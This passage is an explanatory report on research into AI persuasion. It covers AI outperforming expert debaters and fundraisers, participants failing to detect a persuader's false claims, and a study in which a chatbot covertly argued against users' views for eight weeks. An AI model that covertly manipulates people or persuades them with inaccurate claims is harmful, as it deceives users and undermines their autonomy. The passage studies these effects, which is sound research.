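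Language models are already very persuasive when people instruct them to be. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first, elite debaters, including four world champions, moved people's views on British policy issues by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with an unrelated chat. AI moved them 4.6 points further. In another experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to charity. Talking with an AI raised donations by 21.3 pence on average, while talking with a professional fundraiser raised them by 6.6 pence.

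Participants in these conversations could still report any opinion and keep the whole bonus, so an objective that counted only those options would have had the same value before and after.

Participants also had trouble telling when a persuader was misleading them. Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated with whether people felt the persuader had lied (0.05). A rule that lets users decide what counts as manipulation would therefore miss many false claims unless someone else checked the facts.

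When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their views had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Each participant had one conversation with the AI, and the median length was 14 minutes, so the result doesn't show how regular use would affect them.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) tested longer exposure by having a chatbot covertly argue against users' views on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, for eight weeks. This moved their views by only 0.034 standard deviations, barely distinguishable from zero, and the effect didn't clearly grow over time. A single openly persuasive conversation moved views about ten times as much. In this experiment, a ban on hidden influence would have prevented only the weaker form of persuasion.

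Designers can limit persuasion without defining manipulation, but doing so may also limit useful advice. When Hackenburg and colleagues held an AI to roughly a debater's message length and writing speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and it was no more persuasive than debaters who had received extra coaching. Participants also felt they had learned less from it, rating it about 12 points lower on a 100-point scale.
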